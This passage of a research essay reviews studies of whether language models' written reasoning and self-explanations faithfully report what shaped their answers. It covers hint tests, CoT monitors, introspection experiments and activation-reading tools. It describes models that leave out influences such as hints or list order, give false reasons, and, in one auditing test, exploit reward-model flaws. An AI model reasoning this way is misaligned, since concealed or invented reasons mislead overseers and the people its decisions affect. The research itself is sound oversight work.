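METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested this argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). The researchers used mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which are impractical to guess, and kept only those that a model got wrong in all ten attempts. They gave the model a clue to the answer. If it then got the problem right, it had almost certainly used the clue.

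The 131 clues ranged from simple to complex. In one, two colleagues email about a puzzle in which a donkey bites three inches off a piece of pasta and leaves eight. The pasta was therefore eleven inches long, and one of the emails says to add four, so the answer to the mathematics problem is 15. METR counted a clue as requiring written reasoning if the models assigned a probability of 1% or less to the right answer when they had to solve the clue immediately.

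METR examined 21,272 runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B with such clues. In just three of them, the model plausibly neither showed how it worked out the clue nor mentioned using it. Dhoot reports a similar pattern across 11 models in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*. The models often followed simple hints without mentioning them, but seldom did so when the hint required calculation.

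The test partly guarantees this result, because if a model can't solve a clue without writing, the solution has to pass through the text somehow. METR also found that the models wrote the solution in ordinary language that a reader could follow. The test didn't guarantee that, and it may not hold for models trained differently.

METR also used a looser standard than Anthropic. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamed it should multiply 8 by 2, adds 7, and answers 23. This passes METR's standard because the model shows the steps of the calculation, even though it gives a false source for them. Models did not reliably acknowledge the clue when METR required it, even when the clue was complex.

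A separate model that saw only the problem, the reasoning and the answer could still usually tell whether there had been a clue. It identified 99.3% of the runs that used one and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that did not. Few of its flags would be wrong if half the runs used a clue, but if only one in a thousand did, there would be about 38 false alarms for every real case.

The argument from necessity is sound for long calculations, but many of the influences people worry about don't involve them. A model doesn't need to write anything to be swayed by an applicant's postcode or by the order of two applications. Fewer tasks may also require writing as models learn to do more in a single run, so reasoning that people can rely on for one model may become optional for the next.

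### Leaving something out and getting it wrong

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests count every omission as unfaithfulness, although any readable account leaves things out. Written reasoning could describe steps the model really took without mentioning the hint, or mention the hint and be wrong about everything else.

They tested whether models leave hints out merely because a single piece of reasoning is incomplete. For each question, they generated 128 samples and kept the $n$ in which the model switched to the hinted answer. If $c$ of these mention the hint, the chance that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen samples mentions it is

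$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

When the hint came from a professor, this chance rose to nearly 90% for Google's Gemma 3 4B with 16 samples, but stayed below 50% for two small Llama models. It hardly rose for any of the three when the hint was in the question's data or marked with black squares. Zaman and Srivastava infer that models can acknowledge the professor's hint but often leave it out, whereas omitting the other hints is closer to real unfaithfulness.

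I don't think the curves show this. A model that mentions a hint at random in 13% of samples would also have about an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 samples, and one that almost never mentions it would produce a flat line. A user normally sees one sample, so the relevant rate is 13%.

Their other experiment is more informative, because it separates two routes by which a hint can change an answer. Let $x$ be the question and $c$ the reasoning written without a hint, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the versions with one. If $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer, the average direct and indirect effects are

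$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\right], \qquad \text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\right]$$

The direct effect is how much the probability of the hinted answer changes when researchers add the hint but keep the old reasoning. The indirect effect is how much it changes when they remove the hint but keep the reasoning it produced. If the probability is normally 10%, and rises to 35% with the hint alone and to 60% with the new reasoning alone, the direct effect is 25 percentage points and the indirect effect is 50.

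For the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero in all three small models on every set of questions, meaning that the reasoning pushed the model towards the professor's answer even though it did not seem to mention the hint. The direct effect was mostly larger when the data attached to the question gave the answer, and the indirect effect was mostly larger for black squares. However, the model used to detect mentions caught only 31% of those that people had marked, so some of the reasoning classed as not mentioning the hint may have mentioned it.

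An indirect effect shows that the reasoning affected the answer, but it doesn't show that the reasoning fully explains the answer. The model that prefers the second applicant could have a large indirect effect, because its sentence about experience does lead to its choice. But that sentence depended on the order of the applications, which a rejected applicant would want to know. Omitting this misleads anyone who assumes that the reasoning lists everything that influenced the choice.

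*Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint introduces a slight bias that builds up over many steps, none of which looks wrong by itself. If so, the written reasoning may contain no false sentence. The paper restarts the reasoning from different sentences and measures how the distribution of answers shifts.

Sometimes the written steps are false. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) looked for false steps in models' answers to ordinary questions, without planting hints. Some models made an error and later corrected it without saying so, and some used plainly illogical shortcuts on problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. If a calculation contains an uncorrected error but the final answer is right, the written steps can't be how the model reached it. A test that only checks whether a model mentions a planted hint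 would miss these problems.

### Changing the words and the activations separately

To find out when a model uses its written steps to reach an answer, researchers would have to change those steps and the model's internal states independently. While Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate result 21 appeared in its J-space. If a model writes that result down, researchers could change the written 21 to 23 and see whether the answer moves from 49 to 53. In another run, they could keep the written 21 and change the model's internal representation of the number. If the answer followed the text, the model would be using what it wrote. If the answer followed the internal number, the text would at best be a record of the calculation.

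Researchers would need to repeat this test on problems that range from easy to far too long to solve in a single run. If the argument from necessity is right, answers will follow the activations on the easy problems and the text on the long ones. If answers to the long problems didn't follow the text, or followed it only when the wording stayed exactly the same, a reader would have little reason to trust the written steps.

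Detecting influences that the reasoning omits requires a different test, preferably with influences that occur naturally. A model could compare a thousand pairs of job applicants in both orders, giving its reasoning each time. Researchers would measure how much the order and each qualification affected its choices, and check whether the reasoning mentioned the factors that mattered and left out those that didn't. They could also give the model reasoning it had written for the opposite order, to see whether the order affects the choice through the written reasoning or independently of it. People would have to check a sample of the judgements about what the reasoning mentions, and outside researchers would need the full reasoning rather than a summary.

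If the models passed the arithmetic test but never mentioned the order of the applicants, an engineer could use their reasoning to find a mistake in a long calculation, but a rejected applicant could not use it to rule out that the order had caused the rejection.

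## Can a model explain itself better than an outside observer can?

A rejected applicant who can't rely on the model's own explanation could ask an auditor who has studied thousands of its decisions, or an engineer with tools that read its activations. In Nisbett and Wilson's job application study, readers were hardly better at explaining their own ratings than observers who had never seen the application. A model may likewise explain its decisions no better than the auditor or engineer can.

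The answer depends heavily on what the observer knows. A model can easily explain itself better than an observer who has seen one of its decisions, but this is much harder when the observer has seen twenty thousand.

### Two models, one set of decisions

Suppose researchers collect 20,000 of model A's decisions and train both A and a different model, B, to predict what A will do in new cases. Both learn from the same evidence, so if A predicts itself better than B does, it may be drawing on something inside itself. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) calls this the standard test of privileged access and credits it to *Looking Inward* (Binder and others, 2024), which concluded that language models can learn about themselves by introspection. But as Karvonen and colleagues point out, *Looking Inward* found no advantage when the question was whether a hint had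 influenced the model's answer.

If A predicts its own answers better than B does, the result is also hard to interpret, because A can predict its answer to a question by answering the question. Asked what it would give as the capital of Australia, A can work out an answer and report it. The prediction will be right even if A wrongly answers Sydney. B has to rely on its own knowledge of Australia, which may differ from A's. This is a real advantage for A, but it reveals nothing about how A arrives at its answers.

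In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) compared models that know nearly the same things. They asked the models to judge sentences, and compared the judgements with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. They found no evidence that a model's judgements matched its own probabilities better than they matched the probabilities of a very similar model.

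### Models that learn to describe their own features

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, moved the test inside the network. They trained "explainer" models to answer three sorts of question about a fixed target model:

- What kind of text activates a given feature?
- If an activation from "Rome is the capital of" replaces the matching one in "Paris is the capital of", does the target's answer change, and to what?
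- If someone removes a hint such as "Hint: A" from a multiple-choice question, does the answer change, and to what?

The researchers could run the experiments behind the last two questions, so they knew the right answers. The table shows how often each explainer predicted the whole result correctly when the target was Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

| Explainer | Replaced activation | Removed hint |
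|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Before training, Qwen predicted that its answer would change in only 8.6% of the hint cases, but it changed in about half of them. After both models received the same training, Qwen explained itself much better than Llama explained Qwen.

The results for features suggest where such an advantage might come from. Each explainer received a feature from Llama-3.1-8B as a list of numbers, inserted where its input would normally have a word. Li and colleagues trained the explainers only on single features, but also tested them on complete activations from ordinary text. They scored each description from 0 to 100 by how well it predicted which words the activation pattern would respond to. Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7 on its own activations, compared with 21.1 for Qwen3-8B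 and 12.6 for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B.

However, Llama-3-8B, an earlier model, scored 49.3. The 70B model's score also rose to 33.8 when the researchers first trained a map to translate the target's activations into the 70B model's format. Li and colleagues attribute much of the advantage to the similarity between the two models' activations. The term "privileged access" overstates this advantage, since a close relative of the target has it too. The advantage is still useful when training data is limited. With 0.8% of the training examples, Llama reached 71 to 89% of its final performance on the various measures, compared with 24 to 66% for Qwen.

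The result for hints is harder to explain by activation format, because those explainers received only text. But Qwen could have ignored the hint, answered the question again and reported that answer, whereas Llama would have had to learn which questions Qwen gets wrong. The experiment doesn't show whether Qwen did this or knew what effect the hint had.

### Borrowed explanations

Mayne and colleagues tested the explanations that models write without special training. Their measure, the normalised simulatability gain, is the share of a predictor's errors that an explanation removes. They used 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who might have heart disease or two employees who might resign. Every model's explanations helped other models predict its decisions, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%.

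They then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The predictor came from neither family, so it had no special affinity with either.

| Model family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with another family's explanations | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
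| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations did better than other models' explanations in every family, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. The advantage was largest for GPT-5, where the model's own explanations removed 35.9% of a predictor's errors and other models' explanations removed 31.7%. If the predictor got 70 cases in 100 right without explanations, it would get 80.8 right with GPT-5's own and 79.5 with the others, a difference of about one prediction in a hundred. Roughly nine tenths of the benefit would therefore also come from another capable model's explanation.

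Mayne and colleagues go further than their experiment supports when they conclude that self-explanations contain information nobody could derive from a model's inputs and outputs. The other model saw only one case and one answer. If it had first studied a thousand of the target's diagnoses, it might have learned how much weight the target gives to age, and the difference might have disappeared.

The order of writing also matters, because the models sometimes gave the explanation before the answer. The explanation could then have influenced the answer, which a borrowed explanation could not. Most of the models could also use reasoning they had written before replying. Gemma, the only family that doesn't produce such reasoning, had the smallest advantage, though still a clear one.

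An explanation can also be worse than none. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five of their predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in about 6% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 15% for the smallest Qwen model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight ahead and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Someone who had seen only its choices could have predicted this better than someone who believed the explanation. Across all models, the gain from explanations was 6.0% on moral dilemmas and 42.8% on the diabetes task.

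*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared models' explanations of their own answers with those produced by an outside method. Three small models answered questions about a passage, and a separate model predicted their answers to other questions about the same passage. Explanations that the models wrote after answering raised the rate of exact predictions by 2.8 to 4.5 percentage points. The outside method altered parts of the passage to find which sentence had most influenced the answer, and naming that sentence raised the rate by 9.9 to 16.9 points.

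The models' written reasoning improved predictions even more, by 18.4 to 24.0 points. But much of this reasoning was about the passage rather than the model. In one case, the reasoning was that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, which any careful reader could have noticed. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. This matches Mayne and colleagues' results, where most of the useful content was available to anyone and a smaller part was specific to the model.

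### Renaming the parameters

Karvonen and colleagues took experiments by an outside observer much further with CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It starts with thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and samples 30 responses to each. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picks out unexpected behaviour and suggests possible causes. It then edits the prompt to test each cause, and samples 30 more responses to see whether the behaviour still occurs.

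A user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum, with parameters "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down and adds "min". If "max" is 10 and "min" is 2, rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives one from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9. Gemma made this kind of error in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b" without changing the calculation.

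| Change to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Parameters renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Parameters renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Comment added to explain what each parameter does | 73% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |

The names misled Gemma, and names that suggest limits mislead it more than neutral ones do. The rest of the script had little effect. The investigator established this for a dollar or two, without asking Gemma about its reasons.

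The same method can expose false reasons. Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning as it chose two programmes from a list of 14 for a short story. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. When the investigator moved the show from the beginning of the list to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers also overlooked the effect of position on which stockings they chose.

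To test for privileged access, Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into yes-or-no claims, such as "Renaming the parameters would change how often this error occurs by at least 30 percentage points." They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it changed the rate by at most 15, and they excluded claims in between. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on 23,944 claims about Qwen and another on the same number about Llama-3.1-8B, then trained two copies of Llama the same way.

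Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. All four trained copies predicted nearly as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on either model and only read the conversation.

Training improved the predictions. On investigations the models had not seen, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B both scored within 0.03 of Opus in AUC, the chance of ranking a true claim above a false one. Qwen3-8B also improved on a task outside its training, predicting whether its verdict on a personal dispute would change if the user hadn't given an opinion first. Before training, it always answered "yes" and scored 50%. Afterward, it was right about 87% of the time, compared with 78% for Opus. For hints in multiple-choice questions, it reached only 65%, well below Opus.

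Free-form explanations gave worse results. Karvonen and colleagues showed the models' explanations to five predictor models. Before training, the explanations didn't help the predictors, whereas Mayne and colleagues had found that explanations did help. After training, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

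Training changes a model, so the trained Qwen had to predict the behaviour of an earlier version of itself, which may have made the task harder. Karvonen and colleagues tried penalising any change in Qwen's ordinary behaviour during training. The behaviour stayed almost the same, but the predictions didn't improve.

### Why the results disagree

The outsiders in these experiments had seen very different amounts of evidence. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, a model that wrote a substitute explanation had seen one decision, while the outsider in the CHIVE test had learned from nearly 24,000 examples. Models had a small advantage over the first outsider and none over the second, as one would expect if a model's self-knowledge were mostly knowledge of its own habits, which others can learn by watching.

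This doesn't explain Li and colleagues' result, because their outsider trained on the same data as the insider, and they used much the same pair of models as Karvonen and colleagues. But the tasks differed. A model can answer a multiple-choice question again in a single run and report the letter, but it can't write 30 long explanations of a script and count the errors in them before answering "yes" or "no". If Qwen's advantage came from re-answering the question, it should disappear in CHIVE, and it did. Binder and others found no advantage with hints, which fits this explanation less well, unless their two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, gave such similar answers that either could stand in for the other.

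Karvonen and colleagues offer two other possibilities. Privileged access may be fragile, appearing with some models and tasks but not others. Or a model may have to learn how it generally behaves before it can use its internal information. A narrow task with hints requires little of this general knowledge, but 24,000 examples may be too few to learn it for a task as varied as CHIVE. If so, more training data should eventually bring out an advantage, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

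The two studies also looked at different kinds of behaviour, which is probably why explanations helped in one and not in the other. Mayne and colleagues used decisions based on short lists of facts, where a sensible account of what matters will often be right. CHIVE deliberately selects surprising behaviour, which such an account will often get wrong.

### Turning activations into text

An engineer can also look inside the network. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders, in which a verbaliser describes an activation and a reconstructor approximates the activation from that description. The verbaliser receives the activation in place of one word in a fixed prompt. The reconstructor is a copy of the target model cut off at the layer the activation came from.

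The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the real activation, $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt one, and $\bar{h}$ is the average of all activations. If guessing the average every time gives a mean squared error of 1, and the reconstructor's error is 0.3, the FVE is 0.7.

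A copy of the model can't do either job without further training, because it has never been given an activation from the middle of a network in place of a word, and it responds with nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists what a language model must be "thinking about" at the point where each one stops. The verbaliser learns to produce this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that help the reconstructor reproduce the activation, which raises the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8.

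The verbaliser starts by imitating one model's guesses about what another model would be thinking, much as language models learn to explain themselves by imitating people. Later training rewards whatever helps the reconstructor, but it builds on that imitation. When training ends, the verbaliser still writes in the style of the original summaries, with short paragraphs and bold headings.

A further weakness of activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, is that the question itself suggests an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some of their verbalisers to work as oracles, small changes in wording shifted the scores by as much as 10%. In a test about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about how memorable a brand name was.

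### A useful code or a true description

Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can be good enough to rebuild an activation and still be wrong about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found direct evidence of this. They had another model extract individual claims from descriptions and check them against the text that the target model had read, and many of the claims were false. Claims were more reliable when they were about the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring words.

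They also deleted claims one at a time to see how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim made it worse by more on average, but false claims related to the text helped too. In one case, the description claimed that a text about Korean historical records referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of a Korean dynasty, although the text hadn't named them. The title presumably still helped the reconstructor by pointing towards Korean history, so a false claim could help rebuild the activation while misleading a person.

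The researchers also checked whether the descriptions contained hidden codes. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French hardly affected reconstruction, so most of the information seems to lie in what the words mean. But the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training while reconstruction steadily improved, so a better reconstruction score is poor evidence that any particular sentence is true.

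The variance that a description leaves out could also matter. Gurnee and colleagues found that a very small part of a concept's variance can control the answer. An autoencoder with a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.7 leaves out 30% of the variance, which could include the part that determined the behaviour.

A description may also include conclusions that the target model never drew. Suppose an activation represents an engineer's affair and his plan to shut down an AI system. Because the verbaliser is itself a version of Claude, it might conclude that the scenario looks artificial even if the target had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this could happen. They speculate that a verbaliser has less opportunity to make such inferences than a model rereading the whole conversation, because it receives only one activation.

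Li, Ceballos Arroyo and others had raised the same concern about earlier methods in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025). They found that a system could do well on the usual tests without access to the target's activations, and that descriptions often reflected the verbaliser's knowledge rather than the target's. Natural language autoencoders came later, and their developers concede that a language model that only read the input would probably score highly on all of their main tests.

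### Reading activations against reading the transcript

Researchers can test what activation readers add by comparing an observer who has only the transcript with one who also has the tool. Karvonen and colleagues did this with 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B, using an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into labelled features. The table gives the AUC for three observers.

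| Observer | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any observer, and two of the tools made Gemini considerably worse. More tool calls made no difference for Opus. Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings, without success.

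The observers did use the descriptions they read. In one case, Gemma had described a fragment of decompiled code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The autoencoder's descriptions kept mentioning optimisation and never decompilers, which suggested a memorised association. Opus then correctly raised its estimate of how likely Gemma was to say the same thing when shown only the fragment.

In another case, however, the descriptions misled Opus. Gemma had to supply the name of a channel on the streaming site Twitch, which the user hadn't given, and it wrote "xqc". It had copied this from the default setting of a different tool in the prompt. But xqc is also a well-known streamer, and the descriptions were full of famous streamers, which seemed to explain its answer. Opus therefore wrongly concluded that changing the default setting would make no difference.

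The autoencoder's outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Karvonen and colleagues found that the output explicitly stated the cause for only three of the 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour. The J-space readouts had the same limitation.

The same kinds of tools had helped in auditing tests, where an investigator looks for something that researchers have hidden in a model. One test used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Its training had included invented documents about flaws in the reward models that developers use to score replies, and the habits exploited those flaws. According to Anthropic, investigators with a natural language autoencoder discovered this motive in 12 to 15% of attempts without access to the training data, while investigators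 with other tools discovered it in less than 3%.

Karvonen and colleagues think the difference comes from where the cause is. A hidden motive can appear in the activations as a concept that is nowhere in the conversation, so reading it gives an observer new information. In CHIVE, the cause is already in the prompt, and the observer needs to know which of the many visible details mattered.

The auditing result is harder to interpret because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built the verbaliser from the altered Haiku, so its weights carried some knowledge of the invented documents. When it described a recipe as exploiting a flaw in reward models, that description may have come from the activation or from the verbaliser's own training. Either source is good enough for an auditor who only wants to find the motive, but the description is evidence of what the target represented while writing the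 recipe only if it came from the activation.

CHIVE can't show that activation readers are useless for states that leave no trace in the text, such as an unspoken suspicion that a conversation is a test, because every behaviour it covers has a cause that someone can find by editing the prompt. It also didn't let observers change activations, since that would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. But people most want these tools for cases where nothing else can check the answer, and there is little reason to trust them there when they don't help in cases where researchers know the answer.

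### Two copies with different preferences

A fair comparison needs an outside observer that shares the model's knowledge and activation format and differs only in what is being explained. Researchers could create one by training two copies of the same model to judge loan applications, each with different, randomly chosen weights for income, debt and a few other factors, much as Atkinson and colleagues did with products. They would then ask each copy to state the weights it uses and the weights the other copy uses.

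The number of decisions that each copy sees first should vary from none to tens of thousands. A copy that sees none should still describe itself better than it describes its twin if it has any access to its own weights. If the twin catches up after a few hundred examples, the model's explanation saves an auditor some work but contains nothing the auditor couldn't find out. If the model stays ahead after tens of thousands, it is using something that its behaviour doesn't readily show. If it moves ahead only after tens of thousands, Karvonen and colleagues were right that privileged access takes a lot of training to appear. The copies would have to answer immediately, so that neither could work out its own weights by judging imaginary applicants.

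Researchers could use the same pair to test verbalisers, building one from each copy and giving both the activations from the first copy. If both verbalisers described the first copy's weights correctly, the information must have come from the activations. If each described the weights of the copy it was built from, its description would reflect its own preferences. A third observer would see only the applications and decisions, to show how much anyone could infer without the activations.

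Success with planted weights might not extend to ordinary behaviour. The activation readers that found Haiku's planted motive did not help with Gemma's unplanted mistakes. Researchers would therefore need to repeat the comparison on unplanted behaviour, using pairs of models from the same developer that share most of their training but differ in whether they make a particular mistake.

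## Can training make reports faithful?

To judge what training adds, researchers need to know how well models describe themselves without being trained to. The experiments with fictitious characters can measure this because the models learn random preferences from choices alone and can't guess them from common sense.

### Preferences learned from choices

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) introduced this design in *Self-Interpretability*. They gave each of 100 characters one kind of choice to make, such as condos for Macbeth, and drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each of five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. A character prefers the option with the higher score:

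$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i\,\frac{x_i - a_i^{\min}}{a_i^{\max} - a_i^{\min}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the weight, and the fraction converts the attribute's value to a number between 0 and 1. If Macbeth's weights are −60 for floor area and 40 for ceiling height, and we ignore the other three attributes, a large condo (0.9) with an average ceiling (0.5) scores −54 + 20 = −34. A small condo (0.2) with a low ceiling (0.3) scores −12 + 12 = 0, so Macbeth chooses the small one.

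The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per character. The weights each model stated correlated with the weights inferred from its new choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Without this training, the models' answers correlated with the same inferred weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. Imitation alone can't account for the improvement, because the training examples contained no explanations.

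Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest figure they found for people describing their own weights is about 0.80.

The training also helped with 100 new characters whose preferences nobody had planted, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the smaller model. This result is the most encouraging because it concerns preferences the models already had, but it is also the hardest to interpret. A model choosing a cereal for Jean Valjean can base both its choice and its report on common sense. The training may have taught the models to express common sense more consistently on a scale from −100 to 100, and another model might have described the same preferences equally well.

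Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. They accept that training on choices may have separately taught the models to give the right reports, which would be causal bypassing. Ruling that out requires evidence from inside the network.

### Accurate reports arrive late

Atkinson and colleagues looked for that evidence in October 2026, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They kept each model's original parameters fixed and trained an adapter, a small set of parameters added to every layer, on choices for 100 characters. To measure how well the model learned to choose, they correlated the planted weights with those its choices revealed. They also correlated the weights its choices revealed with those it stated. They call this second correlation faithfulness, but it measures only accuracy.

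Models of every size learned to choose well, reaching about 0.9 on the first measure, but most became worse at describing their choices. All but the smallest had given somewhat accurate reports before training, probably because common sense guided both their choices and their reports. Training on random preferences removed that advantage, and only the 32-billion-parameter model's reports began to regain accuracy.

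Atkinson and colleagues then tried other training settings for that model and tracked one run. By step 1,000, its choices matched the planted weights at 0.82, but its reports matched its choices at only 0.25. By step 3,000, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The reports had improved much more than the choices, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

They had picked this run from 15 settings partly because its reports were accurate, so it shows only that such a jump can happen. When they repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma 4, some runs of the 31-billion-parameter version also produced accurate reports, but without the delay. For reasons nobody has explained, the Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with negative correlations, meaning that their reports tended to contradict their choices.

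### Preferences stored too late to report

The 32-billion-parameter model chooses well at both stages but describes its choices accurately at only one. Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter's layers one after another to see when the learned preferences disappeared from the choices and the reports. The critical layers came five or six layers earlier in the version with accurate reports than in the other.

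To report a preference, a network may have to store it early enough for the layers it already uses to put information into words. When someone asks how much weight the network gives a factor, it processes the question layer by layer. If the preference enters the computation only in the last few layers, the layers that could turn it into a stated number may already have run. A choice between A and B needs less further processing, so a preference that arrives late can still decide it.

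To test this, they used the 14-billion-parameter model, which has 40 layers and had failed to give accurate reports after training with adapters on all of them. They trained new adapters on only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers. The models still learned to choose well, and their reports became much more accurate. To check whether a smaller adapter would have this effect on any layers, they also trained adapters on only the later layers. Those models' reports had correlations near zero or below.

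The freezing experiment is better evidence than the removal experiment because the researchers controlled where the model could store its preferences. Its result also fits the finding that Claude's reports depend on the J-space, which is readable mainly in the middle layers. But early storage can't be the full explanation, since Atkinson and colleagues don't know why training moved the preferences in the larger model.

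Another of their results may have the same explanation. When the 32-billion-parameter model could write out reasoning before stating its weights, its reports stayed fairly accurate even early in training. The model processes the words it has written starting from its first layer, so a preference stored in the late layers could influence the reasoning and, through it, the report. The model could also have written out hypothetical choices and inferred its weights from them. The researchers evaluated only one run with written reasoning and tested neither possibility.

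### Comparing the computations behind a choice and a report

If a model uses the same stored preference to choose and to report, the same parts of its adapter should matter for both. Atkinson and colleagues turned this into a test that doesn't require anyone to read the report.

They took the versions from steps 1,000 and 3,000 and added a much smaller adapter to each, trained on one new character's choices. They did this for many characters and kept 32 pairs of models. In each pair, both models chose well, but one had an accuracy below 0.3 and the other above 0.9.

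To find out which parts of the small adapter mattered, they turned it up gradually from off to full strength and estimated how much each part contributed to the change in the model's output. Doing this once for choices and once for reports gives two long lists of scores, $s_{\text{choice}}$ and $s_{\text{report}}$. They compared the lists using cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{s_{\text{choice}} \cdot s_{\text{report}}}{\lVert s_{\text{choice}}\rVert\,\lVert s_{\text{report}}\rVert}$$

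Suppose an adapter has three parts, with scores of 3, 1 and 0 for choices. If their scores for reports are 2, 1 and 0, the similarity between the two sets of scores is 0.99. If the report scores are instead 0, 1 and 3, the similarity is 0.10, because the two tasks rely mostly on different parts.

The average similarity was 0.34 for the models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.16 to 0.36. Reports depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choices also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. The inaccurate models' reports therefore seem to have drawn on a part of the network that held little of the preference behind their choices.

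These scores are estimates, so the researchers also intervened on the adapter. They ranked its parts by importance for one task, switched on only the highest-ranked parts, and measured how much of the whole adapter's effect on the other task this recovered. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the effect. This is direct evidence that choices and reports have a common cause in those models, which grounding requires.

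A low score still can't show that a particular model is confabulating, because scores varied widely among the accurate models and some scored no higher than inaccurate ones. The accurate and inaccurate models were also built on different versions of the 32-billion-parameter model, which could have affected the scores in other ways. Within a single version, characters that the model described more accurately had slightly higher similarity, but the correlation was only 0.20 and its confidence interval began just above zero.

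### What a reward favours

Developers can check a model's reports of planted preferences because they already know the right answers. They lack such answers for most explanations, so they need some other way to decide which ones to reward in training.

If a judge sees only a model's explanations, training the model on the judge's ratings rewards explanations for sounding plausible, whether or not they are true. For example, a bank's model might reject applicants because of their postcodes. It would still be rewarded for explanations that cite their debts, so more training would make its explanations more convincing but no more accurate.

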